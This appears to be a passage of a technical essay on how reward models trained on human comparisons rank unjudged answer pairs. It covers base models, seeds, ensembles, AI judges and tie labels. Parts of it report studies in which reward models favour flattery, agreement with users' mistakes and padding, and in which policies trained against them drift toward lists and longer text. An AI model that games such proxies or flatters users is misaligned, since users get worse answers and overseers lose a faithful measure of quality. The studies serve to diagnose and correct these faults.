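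Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived what one training step does to the score of an answer y that nobody judged. If the features stay fixed,

change in r(y) = step size × (1 − σ(gap)) × ⟨h(y), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Subtracting the formula for F+ from the one for W+ gives the change in the gap between them. In the two-feature example, W+ and F+ differ by (0, 2). The product of this difference with the frank difference (1, 0) is 0, and its product with the warm difference (1, 1) is 2. Training on the frank pair therefore does not change the gap between F+ and W+, while training on the warm pair widens it. In a large model, training on a comparison of two soup recipes can widen or narrow the same gap if the base model represents the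 difference between the recipes somewhat like the difference between frankness and warmth.

With fixed features, a reward model is a linear score like the one in the example but with more weights, so the maximum-margin theorem applies. Razin and colleagues used the theorem to prove that a trained head eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the maximum-margin solution ranks correctly. They assumed single-token answers (a token is a word or a piece of one), plain gradient descent and data that the model can fit perfectly.

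Most developers also train the base model's weights, and in that case the argument rests partly on analogy. The formula for one small step still holds approximately if h is replaced by the gradient of the score, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the score. But the gradients change during training, so the theorem's conclusion no longer follows from adding up the steps. It would follow if the weights moved so little that the gradients stayed nearly constant, as in the early phase that Moroshko and colleagues describe. Small steps and short runs make that plausible for reward models, but no theorem guarantees it.

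Low-rank fine-tuning brings a reward model somewhat closer to the linear case. Developers freeze the pretrained weights and train only small added matrices, which limits how the features can change. The score still depends on products of the trained matrices, so it isn't linear in them, and the comparison with fixed features is only an analogy. Developers also commonly make only one or two passes over the comparisons, because further training tends to make the model memorise them. After so few passes, the model is closer to the table's third step than to the limit, so its starting weights have more influence.

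Regularisation, which penalises some sets of weights, can give a single answer that no longer depends on the path of training, but that answer depends on which weights the developer treats as the default. In the two-feature example, the developer could penalise distance from zero by adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the sum of the two losses. At the minimum, λb then equals the push from the warm comparison, which is always positive, so b is positive and W+ beats F+ however strong the penalty. If the developer instead penalises distance from (0, −5), b at the minimum is −5 plus the warm push divided by λ. The push is always below 1, so b is negative and F+ wins for any λ of 0.2 or more.

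Ye and colleagues suggest thinking of pretraining as a penalty of this second kind, which keeps the weights close to the base model's. They use this idea to motivate their method and don't prove that fine-tuning works this way. If it is roughly right, a reward model keeps much of the base model's ordering for answers that the training comparisons only weakly influence.

Razin and colleagues also tested how much the form of the score matters when the data, the loss and the language model stay the same. They compared reward models that compute the score with a head to models that derive it from the language model's own probabilities, as in DPO. Both kinds were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both ranked every training pair correctly. On paraphrases of those answers, the models with a head still ranked every pair correctly, but the models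 without one ranked only about 2% correctly. The researchers trained all the weights, so the result doesn't depend on fixed features. However, the language models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was crude.

### Length, flattery and formatting as stand-ins

In the two-feature example, length became a proxy for correctness. Better answers in the judged pairs tended to be longer, so training gave length its own weight, which the reward model then applied to every other pair. The same can happen with any feature that is slightly more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

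In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That split is close to even, but it still pushes training consistently toward jargon.

To measure how trained models responded to each feature separately, the researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The model therefore favoured, on average, what people mildly disliked.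 Overall, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in over half of the cases for jargon and vagueness.

Some of the 39.4% disagreement may come from how the study counted ties. People could mark a pair as a tie, but the measure recorded only whether a majority favoured the rewritten answer. If most people saw no difference and the model scored the rewritten answer higher, the pair counted as a disagreement.

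The results for flattery depend on what researchers measure. In the same study, people favoured flattering rewrites about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, while language models acting as judges favoured them 75–85% of the time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for agreement with a user's mistake instead of a flattering tone. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, and the five models they tested then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

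Their results on length resemble the reversal in the two-feature example. For school math problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). An older reward model picked the padded correct answer far more often than the short one. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

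Researchers have also planted stand-ins in training data on purpose. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a standard reward model trained on data containing a sycophantic prefix (an opening phrase that flatters or agrees with the user) was 11.4 points less accurate on familiar kinds of question, and 5.8 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones, than a model trained on clean data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), planted flattering phrases had a similar effect, and the plain Bradley-Terry model generally did worst.

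Benchmarks may not reveal the problem, because they can contain the same regularities. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test for reward models, for surface features that predict which answer is right. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting were the main signs of a wrong answer. A model that had learned only those signs would score above chance on that part.

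### Removing a stand-in

A developer who knows about a stand-in can try to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the model's internal state that best separated padded answers from short ones, which greatly reduced the length bias. The same method failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

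*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that length, flattery and expressed confidence tend to occur together, so correcting a model's reliance on one can make it rely more on the others.

Another approach is to restrict the weights directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with one weight for each named behaviour. Its training labels came from a language model following a written constitution that discourages flattery, yet the fitted weight on flattery was positive. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours and negative weights on desirable ones. In the two-feature example, forbidding a positive weight on length would hold b at zero, and F+ and W+ would tie exactly, which seems a fair reflection of what the annotators said. But this works only because somebody decided in advance that length should not raise an answer's score,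 and in a network with thousands of unnamed features nobody can make that decision for each one.

### Whether the bias is a fault

One objection to this argument is that every learner needs an inductive bias. Two comparisons imply nothing about a third pair unless some assumption connects them, so a model without a bias could only repeat its training data. A bias may also help. Soudry and colleagues point out that most functions that fit a training set perfectly would do badly on new data, and that gradient descent tends to find functions that do well. The reward models that ranked every paraphrase correctly could do so because pretraining had given them features that track meaning.

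Reward models' stand-ins for quality, such as length and list formatting, often match what people prefer. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured list-like answers about as often as the reward models did. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, so a model that ignored length would lose useful information.

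This reply refutes the claim that training fills in the ranking arbitrarily, but it does less to justify the order of any particular pair. A useful test of an order is whether it survives changes that everyone would consider irrelevant. Rewording the answers did not change how Razin and colleagues' models with a head ranked them, which is a good reason to trust the features behind those rankings. The order of F+ and W+ fails the test, because it flipped when the correction made the warm answer a sentence shorter instead of a sentence longer.

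A reward model needs a bias, but that bias also doesn't have to rank one answer above the other in every pair. Learning that corrected answers beat uncorrected ones requires a positive weight on correctness, and in the example a model with a = 1 and b = 0 has learned this. It ranks both judged pairs correctly and gives F+ and W+ the same score. It also puts F+ above W, a ranking that most people would accept though nobody compared the two. Ordinary training doesn't produce this model because giving length some weight too makes the loss slightly lower.

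## Experiments on what the base model and the random seed decide

Researchers can test whether features and starting weights decide how a reward model ranks the pairs that comparisons leave open. They train several reward models on the same comparisons and change only the base model, or only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. If features and starting weights do decide these rankings, the models should do about equally well on held-out comparisons but rank many other pairs differently. Several groups have run versions of this experiment since 2023.

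### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google gave the first large demonstration in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and selected the part of the pretraining text that each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of answers from a helpful assistant.

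Within each size, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The table gives their average accuracy and its standard deviation.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

Equal accuracy leaves plenty of room for disagreement. When people have picked a winner, two models disagree about the pair only if one ranks it correctly and the other doesn't. If both have accuracy a, each gets a share 1 − a of the pairs wrong, and they disagree most when they never err on the same pair. So

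share of held-out pairs on which they disagree ≤ 2 × (1 − a).

For two models with 71.4% accuracy the limit is 57%. On pairs that nobody judged, accuracy sets no limit at all.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time. The count treats all disagreements alike, but some may matter little to the user because the two chosen answers are almost equally good.

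The researchers also checked how the other reward models scored each model's top choice among 16 answers. On average they scored it lower, as expected with noisy scores, because the answer a model scores highest tends to be one it overrates. But the drop was much smaller when the two models shared a pretraining seed. Some of the overrating must therefore have come from pretraining and persisted after fine-tuning with a new seed. Larger models showed the same pattern.

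While training a language model to write summaries with reinforcement learning, the researchers regularly sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was low. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards text unlike anything the annotators saw, where their comparisons constrain the ranking least.

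### What ensembles repaired

One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. As a simplification, suppose that a model's score for an answer is

score = quality + shared error + pretraining error + fine-tuning error,

where the shared error is the same in every model. Suppose also that the pretraining and fine-tuning errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. A single model then has an error variance of 2, apart from the shared error. Averaging five models with the same pretraining seed reduces this to 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, because all five have the same pretraining error. Averaging five models with different pretraining seeds reduces it to 2/5 = 0.4. The shared error stays the same in both averages.

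Comparisons leave an added constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt. If each model has its own constant, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. To combine scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero.

The results matched the pattern in the simplified calculation. For Reddit summaries, the researchers measured how often the answer selected by best-of-n sampling beat an ordinary answer from the starting model. Answers selected by single reward models with 3 billion parameters won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with one pretraining seed and 90% for ensembles with five. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers also tried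 a different judge, a prompted language model that had not seen the comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the researchers found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

The ensembles didn't fix errors that all or most of their members shared. After reinforcement learning with the helpful-answer models, about half of the language model's answers were lists, both for three of the five single reward models and for the ensemble. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of the preferred answers and 8% of the rejected ones were lists. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries, although the summaries annotators preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. A measure of copying from the original post doubled too.

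The result about lists matters most for the completion argument. The comparisons gave lists no visible advantage, yet several reward models with different seeds pushed the language model towards them. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the comparisons determined a ranking. All the base models had the same design and the same source of pretraining text, so they may have extended the comparisons to new answers in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly argue that ensembles tend to reveal uncertainty near the training data, but that far from it every member can make the same mistake.

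The simplified formula also assumes that every answer has a true quality. If the daughter has no preference between F+ and W+, averaging enough models would still produce a stable order, but the stability would come from what the models have in common.

### Ten heads on one base model

A smaller difference than a new pretraining run can also change the scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models with identical settings, built on one of Google's Gemma language models, gave widely different scores to the same answers. The researchers trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, attached nine more heads to it, froze the rest of the network and continued training only the ten heads. The models therefore differed only in their heads, which had 2,048 weights each.

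The ten heads trained together in one network, so they saw the same comparisons in the same order. Most of the variation between them therefore presumably came from their starting weights. This would fit the two-feature example, because a head can keep much of its starting weight on any combination of features that hardly differs between the chosen and rejected answers.

On each of four test sets, the median variance among the ten scores for a preferred answer was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2 points. That much variation would be large for the gap between two answers' scores, but one head could score every answer to a prompt 2 points higher than another head does and still rank the answers identically. Banerjee and colleagues therefore measured the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which was also substantial.

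However, the gap can vary between heads without changing the order. If three heads score F+ above F by 1, 3 and 5 points, the gaps have a variance of 4, but all three heads rank F+ first. The experiment shows that starting weights affect the size of score gaps. The researchers didn't report how often the heads reversed a pair, so it is unclear how many rankings the weights change.

The variation did affect later training. The researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 eighty times against the average of the ten scores, and 29% of the resulting models did worse than the starting model, again as judged by another reward model. When they raised the penalty for drifting from the starting model on answers that the heads scored differently, this fell to 5%, with no significant change in average quality.

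### Base models from different companies

Developers usually choose between base models from different companies, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, rather than between pretraining seeds. These models differ in their design and pretraining text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies how the choice of base model affects the ranking, using a method the same group published in 2025. The researchers give a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer, have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score.

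In the 2025 work, the group applied the method to ten leading public reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama. For each pair of reward models, they measured how much the token rankings differed. Whether the two models shared a base model explained about 27% of the variance in these differences. One developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same comparisons. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

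The 2026 study tested the same ten models with 54 versions of such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships with other people.

For questions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave certain words high scores would not show this reversal, because it would rank those words highly for both kinds of question. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and even the Llama models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words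 (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

The study also used a list of words for moral concepts, with less clear results. The Llama models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both kinds of question, and the Gemma models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. These differences may come from the words themselves and have little to do with values.

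Part of the 27% could reflect model size or training method, because the comparison of ten public models was not controlled. Four used Gemma and six used Llama, but three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama model had more than 8 billion. Several models also came from the same developers.

To check whether the difference already existed in the base models, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give to each word. They used the formula for the best policy in reverse. If reinforcement learning had turned Gemma into Llama, then, apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward would have been proportional to

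log(probability under Llama) − log(probability under Gemma).

On its own, this difference gives too much weight to tokens that both models almost never write. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama scores 6.9, while a token with a probability of 20% under Gemma and 60% under Llama scores only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces 6.9 to almost zero and 1.1 to 0.44.

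In a comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. A further comparison paired each of seven Llama models with each of three Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

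### Identical data, different base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings and number of passes over the data. Every 1,000 steps, they saved each model and ranked its whole vocabulary.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps as the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. By step 4,000 of 9,578, about 88% of token pairs in the Llama model and 93% in the Gemma model were in their final order.

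The researchers trained further pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap between Llama and Gemma became small at around 100,000 comparisons. Probably no annotator had compared "Love" with "Freedom" as one-word answers, so the narrowing suggests that comparisons of ordinary answers contain indirect information about such words, and that shared features let the models use it. At least part of the difference in how these two base models ordered agency and communion words therefore came from a lack of data.

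The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen, a base model from Alibaba, which favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training and remained after the largest run, so it is doubtful that about 100,000 comparisons are enough in general to close such gaps.

The other exception is a pair of public reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Their developers trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons, yet a wide gap remained. The developers had also added a regulariser, a penalty meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues mention that this penalty may also have preserved more of the base model's original ranking, but they did not test this explanation separately.

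In the controlled runs, the researchers tracked only one question over the course of training, with one-word answers and small base models. They also fixed the random seeds so that others could reproduce the results, which meant they couldn't measure how much the gap between Llama and Gemma would vary from one seed to another.

A reward model's preference for "Freedom" over "Love" also doesn't determine how it would rank F+ and W+. The two care-home answers differ in a loosely similar way, since the frank one helps the daughter make a decision and the warm one attends to her feelings about her father. A developer might therefore guess that a Gemma reward model would lean towards W+ more than a Llama one would. Testing that guess would require scores for whole answers, which these experiments did not include.

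### When fine-tuning makes base models alike

By contrast, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found that training different base models on the same comparisons made them more alike. They put different short statements, such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", in front of two copies of the same answer. A reward model that ignored the statements would have no systematic preference between the copies.

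On a dataset of legal advice from Reddit, a Llama 2 reward model scored an answer higher when it began with "I am a woman." than when it had no such statement in 98.8% of cases, and higher than when it began with "I am a man." in about 90%. Putting "I am a woman." in front of the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

The researchers tested seven base models, with sizes from 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Before training, they simply asked each one which copy was better, and each showed its own pattern of preferences. One strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", for example, and another had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit comparisons, the models all favoured "I am a woman." over the alternatives, and their racial preferences became more similar too, though less consistently. (The researchers left out the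 smallest model at this stage because its accuracy was so low.)

The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. On Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers, the models generally gave higher scores to answers that didn't mention gender. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias came from the preference data and relatively little from the base model.

Different measurement methods may explain part of the difference from Christian and colleagues' results. Kumar and colleagues prompted the models before training but used their reward scores afterwards, so some of the apparent convergence could come from the change of method. Their reward models also read both answers together, unlike standard reward models. Their main comparison concerns which copy wins, but two models can both favour "I am a woman." to different degrees. On the legal-advice data, the average size of the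 gender preferences still ranged from 36 to 48 percentage points away from an even split.

The two studies are also compatible as they stand, because the starting point should matter less where the comparisons strongly favor or disfavor a feature. First-person statements may have correlated with popular answers on Reddit strongly enough to have this effect, although Kumar and colleagues didn't identify the cause. The comparisons may have provided much less evidence about agency and communion, which would explain why those differences closed slowly or not at all.

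This convergence also shows that a preference can be reproducible without coming from people's comparisons. One base model after another preferred the copy of a piece of advice that began "I am a woman." to another copy of the same advice, though nobody had compared the two and chosen it. A developer who trained several reward models and checked whether they agreed would have treated this order as settled.

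Kumar and colleagues largely removed the effect on accuracy by adding copies of the training pairs with random statements attached and keeping the original verdicts. The new models had almost no preference between men and women, but they now clearly preferred answers with no statement, even though the added data was based on the assumption that such statements make no difference to an answer's quality.

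### AI judges as annotators

A developer can also have a language model judge the pairs that people tied or never compared. This is cheap enough to do for all six pairs of the care-home answers, including F+ and W+. The comparisons would leave less of the ranking open, but some of the verdicts would no longer be human. The training data would then include whatever choices the judge makes when it has little basis for choosing.

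In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested how language models handle preferences that the available information doesn't determine. They gave four models somebody's ranking of a set of items and asked questions about it. Some questions had a definite answer, while for others the only correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

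One test used bundles of items. Suppose a person ranks four books and must choose between two bundles, the first and fourth books or the second and third. The ranking does not determine which bundle the person would prefer, because the first book is better than the second but the fourth is worse than the third. All four models chose the bundle with the single best item in at least 80% of cases for every type of ranking. They still favored that bundle when it had only one item and the other had twenty. Only a few responses mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

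All four models used the same rule to complete a partial ordering, so a developer who checked one judge against another would find high agreement. A reward model trained on their verdicts could learn "the best single feature decides" as though people had expressed that preference.

Another test left some items out of the person's ranking. The researchers asked either which of two missing items the person preferred, or how the person would rank four items, two of which were missing from the ranking. The prompt included the words "if known". The table gives the share of responses that correctly left the missing items unranked.

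| Model | Two missing items, list of 50 | List of 100 | List of 200 | Ranking of four items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70% | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 50% | 37% | 0–20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 57% | 22% | 0% |

The percentages are rough because each question had only 30 attempts, but the difference between the two kinds of question is large. GPT-5.2 always left the pair open on the longer lists, but when it had to rank four items, it always included the two it had no information about. If AI judges behave the same way, a developer who has them rank several answers at once may get verdicts on pairs that the judges would have left open if asked about each pair separately.

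The wording of the question also mattered. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options helped the models recognise many questions that the information could not settle. But in a test with chains of preferences, it also led Claude to choose that option when the answer followed from the information given. Examples and instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably solve the problem. When the models could write and run code, their programs for comparing bundles and ranking items always contained the unsupported assumption.

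These results may not apply to AI judges that label chatbot answers. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to draw conclusions from somebody else's ranking, while an AI judge reads two answers and gives its own verdict. The four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But AI judges can disagree with people even after reading the answers, as happened with flattering rewrites in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

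### Asking people about the disputed pairs

None of these five studies asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues used automatic judges, Banerjee and colleagues used a larger reward model, and the other three groups compared models with one another or with answers fixed in advance. So when two reward models choose different answers out of 16, we can't tell from these results whether one model chose an answer people would judge worse or whether people have no preference between the two.

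A direct test would take two equally accurate reward models with different pretraining seeds, collect the prompts on which they choose different answers, and show both answers to people. Counting how often people agree with each model would not be enough, because the count would be about even whether people had no preference and picked at random or one answer was clearly better in every pair. In the second case, each model would have chosen the better answer about half the time, because the two are equally accurate.

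The researcher would instead need several people to judge each pair. If five people each pick at random, they will be unanimous on about 6% of pairs (2 × 0.5^5). If each has a 90% chance of picking the better answer, they will be unanimous on about 59%. A high rate of agreement would mean that the models had disagreed about something people could settle, and that more comparisons could correct the model that was wrong.

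A low rate would be harder to interpret. If three people choose the frank answer and two choose the warm one, all five may be certain, or all five may be guessing because the form made them pick. Here too, the researcher would need a form that lets people decline to choose.

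## What a tie label can mean

When an annotator declines to pick a winner, the dataset records that she declined but seldom why. Suppose annotators compare F with W, the frank and warm answers about the care home that each still contain an error, and several of them press "tie". Their reasons could include these:

- Equal value. The annotator grades answers only by the number of factual errors, and each answer has one.
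- A difference too small to notice. The annotator suspects that F reads a little more clearly, but she isn't sure she would think so tomorrow.
- Considerations that pull in different directions. F would help the daughter decide and W would comfort her, and the annotator can't say which matters more.
- Both answers unacceptable. Neither answer asks whether the father can still decide for himself, and the annotator would not show either to the daughter.
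- Not enough knowledge. Both errors concern care-home fees, and the annotator knows too little about fees to judge which error is worse.
- Lack of effort. The annotator earns a fixed sum per pair and presses "tie" after reading the first line of each answer.

These reasons call for different responses. If F and W are equally good, giving them the same score is justified, and if the difference is too small to notice, so is giving them nearly the same score. If the annotator lacked knowledge or patience, someone better informed or more careful could supply a verdict. If both answers are unacceptable, the daughter needs a third one. Conflicting considerations are harder because there may be no verdict to find.

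### The small-improvement test

Two answers are equally good if any third answer that is better than one is also better than the other, and any third answer that is worse than one is also worse than the other. An annotator who considers two answers equally good is indifferent between them. Two answers are incomparable for her if she ranks neither above the other and doesn't consider them equally good.

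The difference shows up when one of the answers gets slightly better. Ronald de Sousa described this kind of test in 1974, and Joseph Raz (1986) and Ruth Chang (2002) developed it into a well-known philosophical argument. Suppose that the error in F is minor, such as the wrong year for a change in the law. (Correcting a serious error might well decide the annotator's choice.) The annotator who is torn between advice and comfort ranks the corrected answer, F+, above F, since the two are otherwise identical. If she had been indifferent between F and W, anything better than F would also be better than W, so she would now choose F+ over W. But correcting the year doesn't help her decide whether the daughter needs advice or comfort, so she still can't rank F+ and W. She was therefore not indifferent between F and W.

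If a tie means equal scores, no reward model can reproduce her three judgments. The tie between F and W requires r(F) = r(W), and the tie between F+ and W requires r(F+) = r(W). F and F+ must then have the same score, but she ranked F+ above F.

The test can rule out indifference but can't establish it. If she had chosen F+ over W, she might have been indifferent at first, or the correction might have been large enough to outweigh the conflict. A developer would have to try smaller improvements to find out which.

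Chang argues that some items of this kind can still be compared, and calls them "on a par". Other philosophers deny that being on a par is a separate relation. Incomparability, as defined above, covers both views, since on either one the items are not equally good.

### Uncertain and imprecise annotators

A sceptic could accept the three verdicts but argue that all the answers lie on a single scale, which the annotator reads imprecisely. Suppose she notices only differences of 1 point or more, and the true values are 0 for F, 0.4 for W and 1.1 for F+. She notices that F+ beats F, because they differ by 1.1, but she can't separate W from F (a difference of 0.4) or from F+ (0.7). Her verdicts are the same as those of someone who finds the answers incomparable.

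We can distinguish the two explanations by improving F+ again, to a version F++ that she ranks above F+. Each improvement was large enough to notice, so F++ is at least 2 points above F. W is less than 1 point above F, because she couldn't rank them. F++ is therefore more than 1 point above W, and she should notice the difference. If she still can't rank F++ against W, this kind of imprecision is not the explanation. The sceptic can reply that people compare a frank answer with a warm one less precisely than they compare two versions of the same text. That is plausible, and a high enough threshold for such pairs could explain any number of undecided comparisons.

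The annotator may instead be uncertain. She may believe that one answer is better but not know which, because she doesn't know how people in the daughter's position usually react to blunt advice. Correcting a year would not help her decide either. A researcher could ask what she would like to know, tell her, and repeat the question some days later. If she was undecided because she lacked facts, she should now reach a verdict and keep it. If she remains undecided with all the facts she asked for, incomparability becomes more likely. But she could still believe that there is a correct balance between candour and comfort that she hasn't found, and no further fact about the case would remove that doubt.

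### A criterion based on choices

In 2006, the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to tell indifference from indecision using only a person's choices. A researcher records every answer the person would be willing to choose from each set. Offered F and W, the torn annotator would take either. She is indifferent if F and W are also interchangeable in all her other choices, and indecisive if she treats them differently when each is paired with some third answer. She is indecisive here, because she would take only F+ when offered F and F+, but would take either when offered W and F+.

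If offered all three, she would take F+ or W but never F. This violates the usual axiom of rational choice. She would take either F or W when they are the only options, and she would take W from all three, so the axiom requires that she also be willing to take F from all three. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom, under which she can reject F because F+ is available and better. Indecision then counts as consistent behaviour, so a researcher need not treat it as an error.

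The criterion is hard to apply to ordinary preference data because annotators usually pick one answer, and a single choice of F doesn't show whether W would have been acceptable too. The criterion also classes the imprecise annotator as indecisive, because F+ separates F from W for her as well. Like the small-improvement test, it rules out indifference but doesn't refute the sceptic.

### What annotation forms offer

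*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early study of learning from human comparisons, had separate labels for ties and for pairs that people couldn't judge. Contractors compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The paper calls the two kinds of pairs "equally good" and "incomparable", and it left only the incomparable ones out of the training data. But the contractors' buttons read "tie" and "can't tell", and the instructions said to use "can't tell" only for clips they didn't understand or found hard to evaluate. "Incomparable" in the paper therefore mostly means that the contractor lacked information.

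"Tie" could also mean that both clips showed failure. In a task where the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, contractors were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and for the Atari tasks they were told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

The instructions also settled some conflicts between criteria in advance. For a hopping robot, movement to the right came first, and height mattered only when the two clips were roughly tied on movement. A contractor who followed this rule never had to weigh distance against height, so the verdict reflected the researchers' priorities. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. They also gave contractors criteria in order of priority, but encouraged them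 to use their own judgement.

The final WebGPT rating had five options, with "Equally good" in the middle. None of them meant "can't tell", so contractors who couldn't decide between two answers had to call them equally good or pick one. Contractors could at first skip questions that made no sense, but the researchers later stopped allowing this because they felt contractors did it too often. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so haste is a less likely reason for a tie than in the robot study.

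*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chatbot models, describes annotators who had to pick a winner in every pair and then grade how much better it was. The lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", covered both tiny differences and uncertainty about which answer was better. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on held-out pairs of its own kind. On pairs with the lowest grade, each model agreed with the annotators' choice only about 55% of the time. On pairs graded "significantly better", the helpfulness model agreed 81% of the time and the safety model 94%. Annotators may have been guessing on the lowest-graded pairs, or they may have had real preferences that the models failed to learn. Annotators also had to pick a winner in the 35% of safety comparisons where both answers were unsafe.

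Users of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote on the answers. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), users who can't choose can continue the conversation until a winner emerges, or press "tie" or "both are bad". "Both are bad" separates out pairs in which both answers are unacceptable, but there is no separate button for users who lack the knowledge to judge.

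The table gives the label an annotator would probably use for each reason. It omits lack of effort because that could produce any label.

| Reason | Christiano and colleagues | Nakano and colleagues | *Llama 2* | Chiang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal value, or too small a difference | Tie | Equally good | Negligibly better / unsure | Tie |
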